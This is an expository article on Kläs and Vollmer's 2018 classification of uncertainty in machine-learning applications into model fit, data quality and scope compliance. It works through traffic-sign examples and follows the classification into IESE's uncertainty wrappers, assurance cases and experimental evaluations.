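# The Fraunhofer IESE classification of uncertainty sources in machine-learning applications

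## Why the authors wanted a new classification

The Fraunhofer IESE classification sorts the reasons why a machine-learning model may give a wrong output into three classes: model fit, data quality and scope compliance. Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer proposed it in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications* (2018), an eight-page position paper for engineers who build such models into cars, medical products and other things that can hurt people. The paper presents an argument and a running example about traffic signs, but no experiments.

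Kläs and Vollmer both worked at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, which does applied research in software and systems engineering. The institute has existed since 1996, according to its *Anniversary* page, and counts well over 2,000 customer projects. It still presents the three classes to prospective customers on its consulting page, *Artificial Intelligence*. The paper appeared in September 2018 at the first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) in Västerås, Sweden, one of five workshops held the day before SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety that dates from 1979. According to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018), at least three reviewers read each workshop paper, and the organisers encouraged work in progress and potentially controversial topics, a description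 that fits Kläs and Vollmer's paper.

### What an error rate leaves out

A data-driven model gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by people. To make a neural network that can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels on thousands of photographs. Developers then run the finished network on test data, which are labelled photographs kept out of training. The error rate is the share of these photographs that the network labels incorrectly.

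The 0.54% error rate that Kläs and Vollmer use comes from a well-known result on German traffic signs. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained 25 networks and averaged their outputs. The combined networks made 68 mistakes on 12,569 test pictures, about half as many as people made.

What Kläs and Vollmer want is a different quantity, prediction uncertainty: the likelihood that a given output is wrong or, where the output is a number, outside a stated range of accuracy. An error rate can stand in for it only as an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test picture in a hundred shows fog and that the network misreads 20% of those. It can then misread 0.34% of the others and still score 0.54% overall:

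0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.34% ≈ 0.54%

A car in fog faces the 20%, and the published figure gives no hint of it.

In the 2012 test, the networks mostly gave low probabilities to their wrong answers. When Cireşan and colleagues set aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest scores, the error rate fell to 0.24%, so roughly 38 of the 68 mistakes were among about 126 pictures. The scores therefore already gave a rough estimate of uncertainty for each picture, which Kläs and Vollmer don't discuss, but relying on them would be risky. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) shows a modern image classifier wrongly labelling one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%.

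Kläs and Vollmer translate the 0.54% error rate into a car that ignores one stop sign in two hundred. Their point about averages holds, but the comparison is loose. The error rate is an average over 43 kinds of sign, Cireşan and colleagues had cropped every picture so that the networks never had to find a sign in a street scene, and a moving car takes many pictures of each sign.

Newer measurements support the worry about fog. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a system with cameras and laser scanning had a miss ratio of 0.72% in fog and 0.52% in clear weather. Surprisingly, the ratio was lower than in clear weather in both moderate rain (0.34%) and heavy snow (0.27%). Engineers who want an estimate for the situation at hand have to measure how each condition affects their particular system.

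### From unprovable models to separate sources

The argument for a new classification starts with the difficulty of verifying neural networks. The main safety standards, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for electronic systems in general, were written when machine learning was not a concern. Formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, does not reasonably carry over to large neural networks, and it is unclear how a reviewer should inspect one. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), an IESE whitepaper, gives a deeper reason, which is that developers can specify only part of the behaviour they expect from a data-driven component. Without a complete statement of the correct output for every possible image, engineers have nothing to verify the network against.

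One response is to keep learned models out of safety-critical functions. A sign recogniser could still advise a human driver, but a car could not rely on it to cross an intersection. Kläs and Vollmer prefer to put the model inside a larger system that runs on deterministic, verifiable rules, an approach other safety engineers had begun to discuss. The model supplies an output and the likelihood that the output is wrong. The system uses these rules to weigh that likelihood against the harm a mistake would do.

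For example, a car may approach an intersection where its model has found no stop sign. If the likelihood of error is low enough, the car drives on. If it is too high, under the rules the car can then use GPS localisation as a second source of information, or slow down to allow time to analyse more pictures.

This moves the safety problem from the model to the estimate. If the estimate is 1% but the true value is 20%, the car will cross the intersection even though its rules work exactly as their designers verified.

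Slowing down also helps against some causes of error but not others. If each image had an independent 10% chance of misleading the model, three in a row would all mislead it once in a thousand times, but mud on the lens would spoil all three. The results in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* involve temporary problems. At lower speeds a sign stays in view for more frames, so the system can recover from a brief obstruction or a change of light. The right countermeasure therefore depends on the cause, which seems the best reason to know where an uncertainty comes from as well as how large it is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a related point about their own distinction, that someone who must decide at once may have no use for the source of the uncertainty. The source starts to matter when one can refuse, delay or gather more information, and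 a car at an intersection can usually do at least one of these.

The requirement that the estimate fit the situation is also undisputed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who cares about the reliability of her own test result, not the test's average reliability.

The least secure step in the argument is the last, that engineers must measure several sources of uncertainty separately. Even if the estimate must fit the situation, they could train a model to give each picture a single uncertainty score without identifying causes. Kläs replies in the whitepaper that knowing a picture has low resolution does not help a network recognise what is in it, so many training methods will discard that information, even though it would signal a doubtful output. Something outside the model therefore has to measure it. That is a good reason to treat input quality separately, but it does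 not show that there should be three classes. Kläs and Vollmer give a more practical reason, that each of their sources needs its own means of detection and its own way of coping. IESE later followed that plan in its "uncertainty wrapper" software, which *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes.

### The complaint about older classifications

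Many classifications of uncertainty existed by 2018, and Kläs and Vollmer list several. They say these schemes help people think about uncertainty but are hard to use for quantifying the uncertainty of predictions. Some have blurred boundaries, and some have no direct link to how people build and test models. Others have categories that nobody can quantify and tell apart in a real machine-learning project. Their example is a 2001 scheme for simulation models by the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, which has six categories, including parameter, structural and interpolation uncertainty. The paper makes this argument in one sentence, without a worked example.

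Their example of a blurred boundary is the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, the most widely used distinction in the field. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle the second question, while the first stays uncertain until the coin lands.

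Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction, and they show how to make it exact. Fix the kind of input, the possible outputs, the family of models under consideration and the probability distribution that produces the data. Three predictors then matter: the best conceivable one, *f\**; the best one within the chosen family, *h\**; and the one that training actually yields, *ĥ*. If *R* stands for expected loss, roughly the average cost of mistakes, then

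R(ĥ) = R(f\*) + [R(h\*) − R(f\*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h\*)]

The first term on the right is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, and it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The two bracketed terms correspond to epistemic uncertainty. One arises because the model family may be wrong, and the other because training data are limited. The algebra is trivial, but it assigns every part of the loss to exactly one term.

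The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sharp as long as the setting stays fixed, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it looks "somewhat blurry" otherwise. Some pictures in the German traffic-sign data measure only 15 by 15 pixels, and at that size speed limits of 30 and 80 may look the same. No model can do better from those pixels, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. A sharper camera would make the digits distinguishable, and the remaining uncertainty would be epistemic because it would come from a lack of training on the new pictures. The complaint therefore holds for engineers, who do change cameras, but has much less force for a researcher comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset.

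Later work has criticized the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more strongly than Kläs and Vollmer did. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual measure. Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that disappears with more training data. It is measured by mutual information, which here is how much the unknown state of the world would reveal about the answer. In Young's counterexample, the only possible inputs are 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0 and a label set by a fair coin flip, while the label at input 1 equals a hidden bit. Examples at input 0 carry no information about that bit, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty at input 1, though a single example at input 1 would remove it. The measure therefore classes all the uncertainty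 at input 1 as epistemic, even though none of it meets the definition.

The methods that estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also have problems. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested a common one, an ensemble of separately trained networks, on artificial data where they knew the true noise. In a region with almost no noise but a function that is hard to learn, the ensemble wrongly reported inflated aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, because the noise estimate included the networks' systematic error. Waegeman also co-wrote the 2021 survey, so this criticism comes from a researcher who uses the two categories himself. Kläs and Vollmer asserted in 2018 that such categories are hard to separate and quantify, and the evidence for this is now much stronger.

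Their remaining complaint, the missing link to building and testing, is the least fair to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Developers can use high epistemic uncertainty to find where new training data might help, and some algorithms use it to choose which examples people should label next. But the distinction isn't linked to the operation of an individual car, where it is useful to know whether something is wrong with the image the car has just received.

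The aleatoric/epistemic scheme and Kläs and Vollmer's scheme serve different purposes, so they compete less than the complaint suggests. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses the aleatoric/epistemic pair to sort uncertainties by their nature and a different pair, statistical and systematic, to sort them by source. The categories in one pair don't line up with those in the other. Kläs and Vollmer's scheme also sorts by source. With a foggy picture, for example, part of the uncertainty may be aleatoric, because the fog has hidden the digits, and part epistemic, because the training set held few foggy pictures. A developer deciding whether to collect more foggy pictures needs to know how much of the uncertainty is of each kind. An engineer writing the rules for the intersection needs to know how thick the fog is and how far the error rate rises at that thickness, but can do without the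 aleatoric/epistemic split.

### What "practice-driven" means

Kläs and Vollmer based the "practice-driven classification" of their subtitle on the usual steps in a machine-learning project, not on a survey of practitioners. They looked for the points at which uncertainty enters, using CRISP-DM, a standard process model for data-mining projects, as their template. Its six steps are understanding the business or domain, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment.

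In the traffic-sign example, the developers first decide that the model should recognise signs in all possible driving conditions of a passenger car on public roads in Germany. They collect raw data by sending pilot cars around the country for several months, or they use an existing set of more than 50,000 pictures. To clean the data, they may throw out pictures that are very dark, blurred or full of lens flare, and they adjust the contrast of the rest. They use some of the cleaned pictures to build the model and the others to test it. If the test goes well, they put the model into a driver-assistance system with a stated error rate, such as 0.54%.

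Deriving the classes from this sequence is useful because each class corresponds to a step at which somebody can take a measurement. That doesn't show that working engineers find the classes helpful. The abstract describes the scheme as "usable and useful in practice", but in 2018 the case studies that might have supported this claim had only been planned. The walk-through does reveal a problem that an error rate alone hides. If the developers discard dark and blurred pictures before they split the data, the 0.54% describes the model's performance only on good pictures, although the camera on the finished car will still take dark and blurred ones.

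## The three sources and where their boundaries lie

Kläs and Vollmer depict the three sources as layers of an onion, with model fit at the core, data quality around it and scope compliance on the outside. An estimate for an inner layer is reliable only if there are no problems in the layers outside it. For example, an error rate measured on clean images is of little use for a car driving in fog, and one measured in German fog is of even less use for a car in New York.

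Kläs and Jöckel's IESE poster *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* illustrates the layers with a camera system that reports a speed limit of 50 in three situations. At a dry spot in Mannheim, the likelihood of error is below 0.2%. With 7 mm of rain an hour at the same spot, it is below 1.7%. When the GPS position is in New York, the poster gives only "<100%", which provides no assurance.

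### Model fit

A data-driven model only approximates the true relationship between a picture and the sign in it, because it has a limited number of parameters, input variables and training examples. Model fit uncertainty is the uncertainty these limits cause even when the pictures are clean and typical. Developers measure it by the model's error rate on cleaned test data.

Kläs and Vollmer keep the existing test procedure but treat the error rate as an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty that remains in use. This estimate assumes that the test pictures represent the setting in which the model works, and that the data are of uniformly high quality in the test and on the road. A random split makes the test pictures resemble the rest of the cleaned data, which may still differ from the data on the road.

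The bound applies to the average, since a large, well-lit stop sign may be easier to classify than most test pictures. The error rate is also an estimate, so Kläs recommends confidence intervals. With about 12,600 test pictures, a 95% interval around the 0.54% error rate runs from roughly 0.4% to 0.7%.

The name "model fit" is slightly misleading, because what Kläs and Vollmer call model fit includes the part of the test error that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Developers can reduce the rest, but Kläs notes a trade-off. A more complex model can follow the true relationship more closely, but it also depends more on chance features of its training set.

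### Data quality

Data quality uncertainty is the additional uncertainty caused by the current input being of lower quality than the cleaned data. Kläs and Vollmer's examples are a lower-resolution camera, a damaged lens, difficult light, rain and fog.

Some invented numbers show how this source relates to model fit. Suppose that 90% of pictures are clear and the model misreads 0.3% of them, while the other 10% are foggy and it misreads 5% of those. The average error rate is then

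0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.77%

Model fit accounts for 0.3%, and fog adds 4.7 percentage points when present. Developers will report 0.3% if they discard the foggy pictures and 0.77% if they keep them. Both figures are too low in fog, and the second is too high on a clear day. If the car ends up in a valley where 30% of pictures are foggy, the average rises to 1.71%, but the separate figures for clear and foggy pictures still hold, so developers who measure each condition separately don't need to predict how often it will be foggy.

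Kläs and Vollmer ask developers to test the system with degraded inputs to find out how much each problem raises the error rate. They also ask them to measure input quality, both for the raw data and for the pictures the system receives in use. Without the quality measurement, the engineers would know that fog raises the error rate by 4.7 points, but the car could not detect when to apply that figure.

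Both are difficult. Kläs points out that badly degraded pictures are rare in a representative sample and hard to collect. Existing data quality standards are also of limited help, because they mostly concern structured data, such as tables, and the needs of a human decision maker. To get around the shortage of pictures, Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández simulated bad conditions in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (2019). They added seven problems to pictures from the German benchmark: rain, darkness, backlight, motion blur, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens and steam on the lens. For each problem, one layer determines which pixels change and another determines their colour. The problems also interact; for example, steam on a lens looks darker at night. Jöckel and colleagues didn't measure how much each problem raised the error rate.

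The word "additional" implies that worse conditions lead to more errors. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the addition can be negative, as with the camera and laser system that missed fewer signs in heavy snow than in clear weather.

The boundary between data quality and model fit is also less clear than in the onion model. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the classification to flow cytometry, in which lasers identify blood cells by the light from fluorescent markers. In one sample, two cell populations overlapped so much that the chosen markers couldn't separate them. Jöckel and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the input and recommend a new blood sample or different markers. But markers are input variables, and Kläs and Vollmer list a limited choice of input variables as a cause of model fit uncertainty. So of the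 two remedies for the same overlap, a new sample would address data quality and different markers would address model fit.

Later IESE papers, including the one on flow cytometry, call this source "input quality". The new name is better because "data quality" sounds as if it covers the training data, while the definition concerns the picture the model is currently processing. Fraunhofer IESE still uses "data quality" on its consulting page.

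### Scope compliance

Scope compliance uncertainty is the likelihood that the model is currently being used outside the scope it was tested for. Kläs treats an application scope as a statistical population, a set of things or events that share common properties and are limited in time and space. An example is all valid traffic signs in Germany as perceived by passenger cars in 2016.

One cause is using a model outside its intended scope. For example, a model tested on German signs may be used in a country that doesn't follow the Vienna Convention, the treaty that standardises road signs. The remedy is to monitor the car's position and speed, the temperature, the date and the time of day, and compare them with the boundaries of the scope. For boundaries that nobody thought of in advance, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike those seen before.

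The other cause is test data that don't represent the intended scope. If pilot cars collected pictures only from May to October, the test set will probably contain no snow-covered signs. To detect such gaps, developers should record details such as position, date and temperature with every picture, then compare the distribution of these values with the one they expect in the intended scope. In this example, the comparison would immediately show that the winter months are missing. Kläs also recommends random or stratified sampling to prevent such gaps.

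A monitor in the car cannot replace this second check. Kläs and Vollmer define the source by the scope that the tests covered, but their monitor compares the car's situation with the intended scope. A car on a German road in January is inside every boundary of the intended scope, even if nobody tested the model on a winter picture. The tested scope and the intended scope coincide only if the developers have already made sure that the data are representative.

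### Three different kinds of number

Kläs and Vollmer call their three constructs clearly separated and measurable, but they produce different kinds of numbers. Model fit is the probability of an error, data quality is an increase in that probability, and scope compliance is the probability of being in the wrong place or situation. Suppose, in the fog example, that there is also a 2% chance that the car has crossed a border. An engineer can add the 4.7 points for data quality to the 0.3% for model fit, but can't add the 2% without knowing how often the model fails across the border, where it might still read most signs correctly.

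Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, fill this gap by assuming that outputs outside the scope are never correct, since nobody can collect a representative sample of everything there. This turns a 2% chance of being out of scope into a 2% chance of error, and it would explain the "<100%" for New York. The assumption is safe but crude, because it treats a short trip into Austria the same as a trip to a country with completely different signs.

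In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, several of them from IESE, tried to measure the error rate instead. Their method compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data and converts the statistical distance between them into an expected share of wrong outputs. Their "scope compliance" is therefore an error probability for a batch, not a single picture. An engineer who combines results from different IESE papers has to check which quantity each paper calls "scope compliance".

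### Snow: a bad picture or a missing one?

Kläs and Vollmer classify snow-covered signs under scope compliance because the pilot cars drove only from May to October. But snow hides a sign much as dirt does, and Jöckel and colleagues treat dirt on a sign as a quality problem. By 2019, IESE researchers were also listing snow on a sign as a quality problem.

In the 2018 example, snow is a scope problem because of when the cars drove, not because of what it does to the picture. If they had driven until March, the raw data would have included snowy signs. The developers could then have measured how often the model misread them, and snow would have become one more condition like fog. *IceVisionSet*, a collection of Russian traffic scenes described in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021), contains only winter scenes. For a model tested only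 on those pictures, a sunny day in July would be outside the scope.

The later IESE papers don't settle the boundary either. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* gives the clearest rule, that quality factors are conditions that may occur within the target application scope. But Farhad and colleagues used artificially corrupted pictures of German signs as examples of out-of-scope input, and justified this partly by changes in the weather. Rain on a lens can therefore count as a quality factor or as out-of-scope input, depending on the paper.

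Under the rule in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, the boundary between input quality and scope depends on how the developers specify the scope. The study covers detecting pedestrians up to 25 metres from a vehicle in a German city, in a wide variety of weather, and treats distance as a quality factor. A pedestrian's distance is therefore a matter of input quality at 24 metres and of scope at 26 metres, although the two images hardly differ.

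The wording of the scope affects the uncertainty. In Kläs and Jöckel's example, 7 mm of rain an hour leads to an uncertainty below 1.7%. If the developers had limited the scope to dry weather, the same picture of the sign would be out of scope, and its uncertainty would be 100% under Kläs and Sembach's worst-case assumption. A narrower scope requires less testing, but the car can rely on the model less often. A wider scope is justified only if the tests cover it.

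The scope in the 2018 paper is all driving conditions on public roads in Germany, which includes snow. By the later rule, a snow-covered sign is therefore a quality problem, and the scope problem is that the test set lacks such signs. It seems sensible to treat snow as out of scope until somebody has measured its effect, and as a quality factor after that. The boundary then depends on what the developers have tested, which is useful to know, but it can change as they test more.

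### New signs

According to Kläs, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. Such changes are an example of concept drift, a change over time in the true relationship between inputs and correct outputs. Kläs considers concept drift unavoidable in the long run because test data always come from the past. He classes it as a special type of scope non-compliance.

That works if the scope has a date. A sign introduced in 2017 is outside the population of signs that cars perceived in 2016. But the scope in the 2018 paper has no date, so a new sign on a German road is inside it. The picture may be sharp, and the position, speed and temperature may be normal. A date check would catch the problem, but it would also put every sign out of scope from 1 January, including unchanged stop signs.

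"Concept drift" also covers different problems. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) use the term for any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and they note that definitions vary. An authority can change the meaning of an existing sign, which changes the correct label for old pictures, or introduce a new sign for which the model may have no correct label. For example, a network trained on the 43 classes of the German benchmark has to misclassify a 44th sign as one of those 43.

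Signs missing from the benchmark cause the same failure even if they are decades old. The cause is unrepresentative data if the sign is old and drift if it is new. Developers can respond to both by adding pictures and retraining, and synthetic pictures let them do this before pilot cars have photographed enough real signs. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) contains 105,500 synthetic pictures covering 211 classes of German sign, including some published in 2020. Because the response is the same for old and new signs, classifying new signs under scope is defensible, but the monitoring that Kläs and Vollmer propose wouldn't find them, so somebody has to follow changes in the traffic regulations.

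### Wrong labels

The most serious gap is that the classification has no class for wrong labels in the test data. An error rate measures how often the model disagrees with the labels, so a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong, and a wrong prediction counts as a success when the label is wrong in the same way. Data quality doesn't cover these mistakes because it concerns the input during use, when there are no labels. They end up in the figure for model fit, where they look like a weakness of the model or go unnoticed.

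Label errors are common enough to matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had at least 11 people judge each object in existing street-scene datasets. The original class was wrong for 2.6% of the objects in KITTI but only 0.1% in Cityscapes. In both datasets, missing labels were far more common than wrong classes.

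Neither figure applies directly to the German sign benchmark, but they show how much wrong labels could distort a reported error rate. If 0.1% of the benchmark's labels were wrong, the true error rate behind the reported 0.54% would be between 0.44% and 0.64%. If 2.6% were wrong, the networks would have had to agree with most of the wrong labels to disagree with only 0.54% of all labels, and their true error rate would be between 2.06% and 3.14%, roughly four to six times the "lower bound".

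A model can learn to agree with wrong labels if the training data contain the same mistakes. Gruber and colleagues, who treat errors in labels separately from errors in inputs, show what happens when the answer is yes or no. For a given input *x*, the model learns

P(label yes | *x*) = P(truly yes | *x*) + P(false yes | *x*) − P(false no | *x*)

Suppose the true probability is 10% and annotators mislabel 5% of cases of either kind. False yeses then make up 4.5% of all cases and false noes 0.5%, so the model learns a probability of 14%, and more data with the same mistakes won't correct this.

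Label errors are also hard to separate from poor input quality. In a set of small photographs that many people had labelled, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that 62% of the wrong labels, but only 10% of the right ones, were on pictures where fewer than 90% of people chose the true class. If this also holds for traffic signs, part of the extra error that developers measure in fog will come from annotators who couldn't read the signs either. Poor input quality can also be mistaken for label error. When the researchers used disagreement between model and labels to estimate the share of wrong training labels, visual noise in the held-out pictures inflated the estimate by 13 to 19 percentage points, although the training labels hadn't changed.

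In one blood sample from the flow cytometry study, the model correctly identified a cluster of natural killer cells, but the manual analysis used as the reference wrongly included other cells. IESE's software marked the disputed cells as highly uncertain because it had learned from manual labels how often the model's output would differ from them. Jöckel and colleagues conclude that a user who inspected the plot would accept the model's answer. Without that inspection, an automatic system would have treated a correct answer as a probable mistake.

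## How the classification became a method for running systems

The onion model lists where uncertainty can come from, but a car on the road needs a numerical estimate of how uncertain its model's output is for each camera image. Kläs and Sembach designed the uncertainty wrapper to provide this. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* describes the wrapper as software that surrounds an existing model and adds an uncertainty estimate to each output. The wrapper leaves the model unchanged and works with any kind of model because it doesn't depend on the model's internal workings.

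### Inside the wrapper

The wrapper can use data that the model doesn't. In the traffic-sign example in *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (2021), the model interprets the camera picture, while the wrapper also reads a rain sensor and the car's GPS position. A "quality model" turns these readings into quality factors, such as the level of rain. If no sensor exists for a problem, developers can train a second neural network to recognise it in the picture.

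A decision tree then estimates the error rate from the quality factors. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether rain is falling at more than 5 mm an hour. Each path ends in a "leaf", and all situations that reach the same leaf get the same estimate. To build the tree, an algorithm uses pictures for which the developers know both the quality factors and whether the model was right. It selects the questions that best separate situations with many errors from situations with few. Safety engineers can read the tree and check whether its questions make sense.

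The error rates on those pictures would be too low, because the algorithm chose its questions to fit them. Developers therefore run a separate set of calibration pictures through the finished tree and count the model's mistakes in each leaf. The two sets can have different weather. The pedestrian study in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* varied the weather evenly in the first set, which gave the algorithm plenty of rare conditions to learn from. It based the weather in the calibration set on ten years of observations, so that the counts would be representative of the intended scope.

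A count from a limited number of pictures could be low by luck, so the wrapper reports an upper bound at a chosen confidence level. If a leaf contains *n* independent calibration pictures and the model got all of them right, the bound *u* at confidence level *C* follows from

(1 − u)ⁿ = 1 − C

With 200 pictures and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 3.4%. A bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence, as in Kläs and Jöckel's example of a dry day in Mannheim, takes about 4,600 pictures without a mistake. Extra questions make the estimates more specific, but they leave fewer pictures in each leaf and so loosen the bounds.

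In a separate part of the wrapper, a "scope model" checks facts such as whether the GPS position is in Germany, and a "scope compliance model" turns the results into a probability that the car is outside the scope.

Input quality and scope compliance each have their own components, but model fit is part of the error rate in every leaf, because the calibration counts include mistakes on clear pictures. The wrapper therefore gives the car one figure for model fit and input quality together. To separate them, an engineer has to compare a leaf for good conditions with a leaf for bad ones.

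### Combining the estimates

Let *p*ᵢₙ be the probability of an error when the model is inside its scope, and *p*ₒᵤₜ the probability that it is outside. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine them under Kläs and Sembach's assumption that outputs outside the scope are always wrong:

p ≤ pᵢₙ(1 − pₒᵤₜ) + pₒᵤₜ = 1 − (1 − pᵢₙ)(1 − pₒᵤₜ)

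With a 5% error rate inside the scope and a 1% chance of being outside it, the formula gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95%. It doesn't require errors and scope to be independent, because *p*ᵢₙ already refers only to situations inside the scope.

The worst-case assumption matters more as the model improves. If the in-scope error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the total is still about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that an input is out of scope. Improving the network further would barely lower the total.

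### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Kläs and colleagues use the same split in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. In their example, a car must stop at stop signs, and the dangerous failure is missing a sign without warning that the output may be wrong. The probability of this failure must be below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence.

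If the car never leaves its scope, test results are enough. The model must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test pictures of stop signs. This limit is 0.149% instead of 0.2% to allow for chance in the sample.

But cars cross into France and authorities redesign signs, so Kläs and colleagues assume a 0.05% chance of being out of scope. This uses up a quarter of the 0.2%. They then add a check that warns the car about doubtful outputs, which is a job for an uncertainty wrapper. In the example it catches 85 of about 200 missed signs, which justifies a claim of at least 30% at the required confidence. Finally, they assume that half of the out-of-scope cases involve cars outside Germany and that GPS detects 99% of these. If *d* is the share of in-scope failures detected and *g* the share of out-of-scope cases detected, the bound becomes

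p ≤ pᵢₙ(1 − pₒᵤₜ)(1 − d) + pₒᵤₜ(1 − g)

Kläs and colleagues write 1 − *p*ₒᵤₜ − *d* instead of the product of the first two brackets. This understates the risk by less than one in a million here.

Each row of the table adds one step to the argument. The percentages are the highest failure rates that testing may establish, as upper bounds at 99.99% confidence.

| Evidence included | All labels correct | 0.1% of labels wrong |
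|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% chance of being out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Detection of 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Whether a system passes can therefore depend on the wrapper. A model with a failure rate of 0.2% would fail once uncertainty about scope compliance is included, but it would pass if a check in the wrapper caught 30% of its failures.

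The last column covers wrong labels, for which the 2018 classification has no class. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, so they add the share of wrong labels to the failure rate. When only test results are used, the model must then miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149. They discuss this under "data quality", meaning the quality of the test data, not of the car's current picture.

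All these numbers are illustrative, and the least certain is the chance of being out of scope. Kläs and colleagues say that it usually can't be estimated from statistics alone, so it has to rest partly on expert judgement. It also grows over time as signs and streets change. Without the GPS check, even a model that never failed a test would miss the target once this chance reached 0.2%. An argument of this kind therefore holds only for a limited time, which engineers can extend by updating the model and its tests.

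### What the experiments tested

IESE usually evaluates wrappers by their Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. If an estimator gives an output a 10% chance of being wrong, it scores 0.01 when the output is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. A lower average is better. A useful comparison is an estimator that always reports the average error rate *e*, which scores *e*(1 − *e*), called the variance in the papers.

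In 2021 Jöckel and Kläs compared the wrapper with an ensemble of neural networks on traffic signs. The wrapper's Brier score was slightly worse, but according to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, its estimates are easier to interpret and have a statistical guarantee. Jöckel and Kläs also tested less than ideal conditions, such as limited training data, and concluded that the wrapper was especially beneficial there. Limited training data is a cause of model fit uncertainty, the core of the onion.

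A later experiment shows more clearly how much information about input quality improves uncertainty estimates. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used 1,307 series of pictures from the German benchmark, each taken as a car approached a sign. They added nine problems, including rain, haze and a steamed-up lens, in realistic combinations based on weather records and street locations. The network misread 7.89% of the test pictures. An estimator that always reported this average would score 0.0726, where lower is better. The original wrapper, which assesses each picture separately, scored 0.0661, so knowing the quality of the picture improved the score by only 9%.

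The gain was much larger when Groß and colleagues used several pictures of the same sign. A majority vote among the pictures seen so far reduced the average error rate to 5.57%, and the Brier score fell to 0.0498 with the original wrapper's estimates. A new wrapper that also considered the earlier pictures lowered the score to 0.0356. Its two most useful new factors were the share of earlier outputs that agreed with the vote and the total certainty of those outputs. Both depend on the network's outputs, so this second improvement didn't come purely from measuring input quality.

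The new wrapper could guarantee an uncertainty of 0.72% in 65.9% of cases, with 99.9% confidence. That is low for a network that misreads one picture in thirteen, but still well above the 0.2% in the stop-sign example. Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive pictures, which treats the errors as independent. The results were badly overconfident, as the example of mud on the lens suggests.

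In the flow cytometry study, Jöckel and colleagues split blood samples from 100 healthy donors into 33 for training the models, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, always reporting the average error rate would score .00468. A basic wrapper that used only the intensity of the fluorescent markers scored .00311. The score fell to .00279 when the researchers built separate trees for cells that the network had identified as lymphocytes and for all other cells. Adding a measure of how densely similar cells clustered reduced it to .00255.

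The fall from .00311 to .00279 shows that the network's error rate depends on which answer it gives, which is closer to model fit. It is not evidence about input quality, because the wrapper gained no new information about the cells. The basic wrapper's advantage over the average and the further gain from density are better evidence for input quality.

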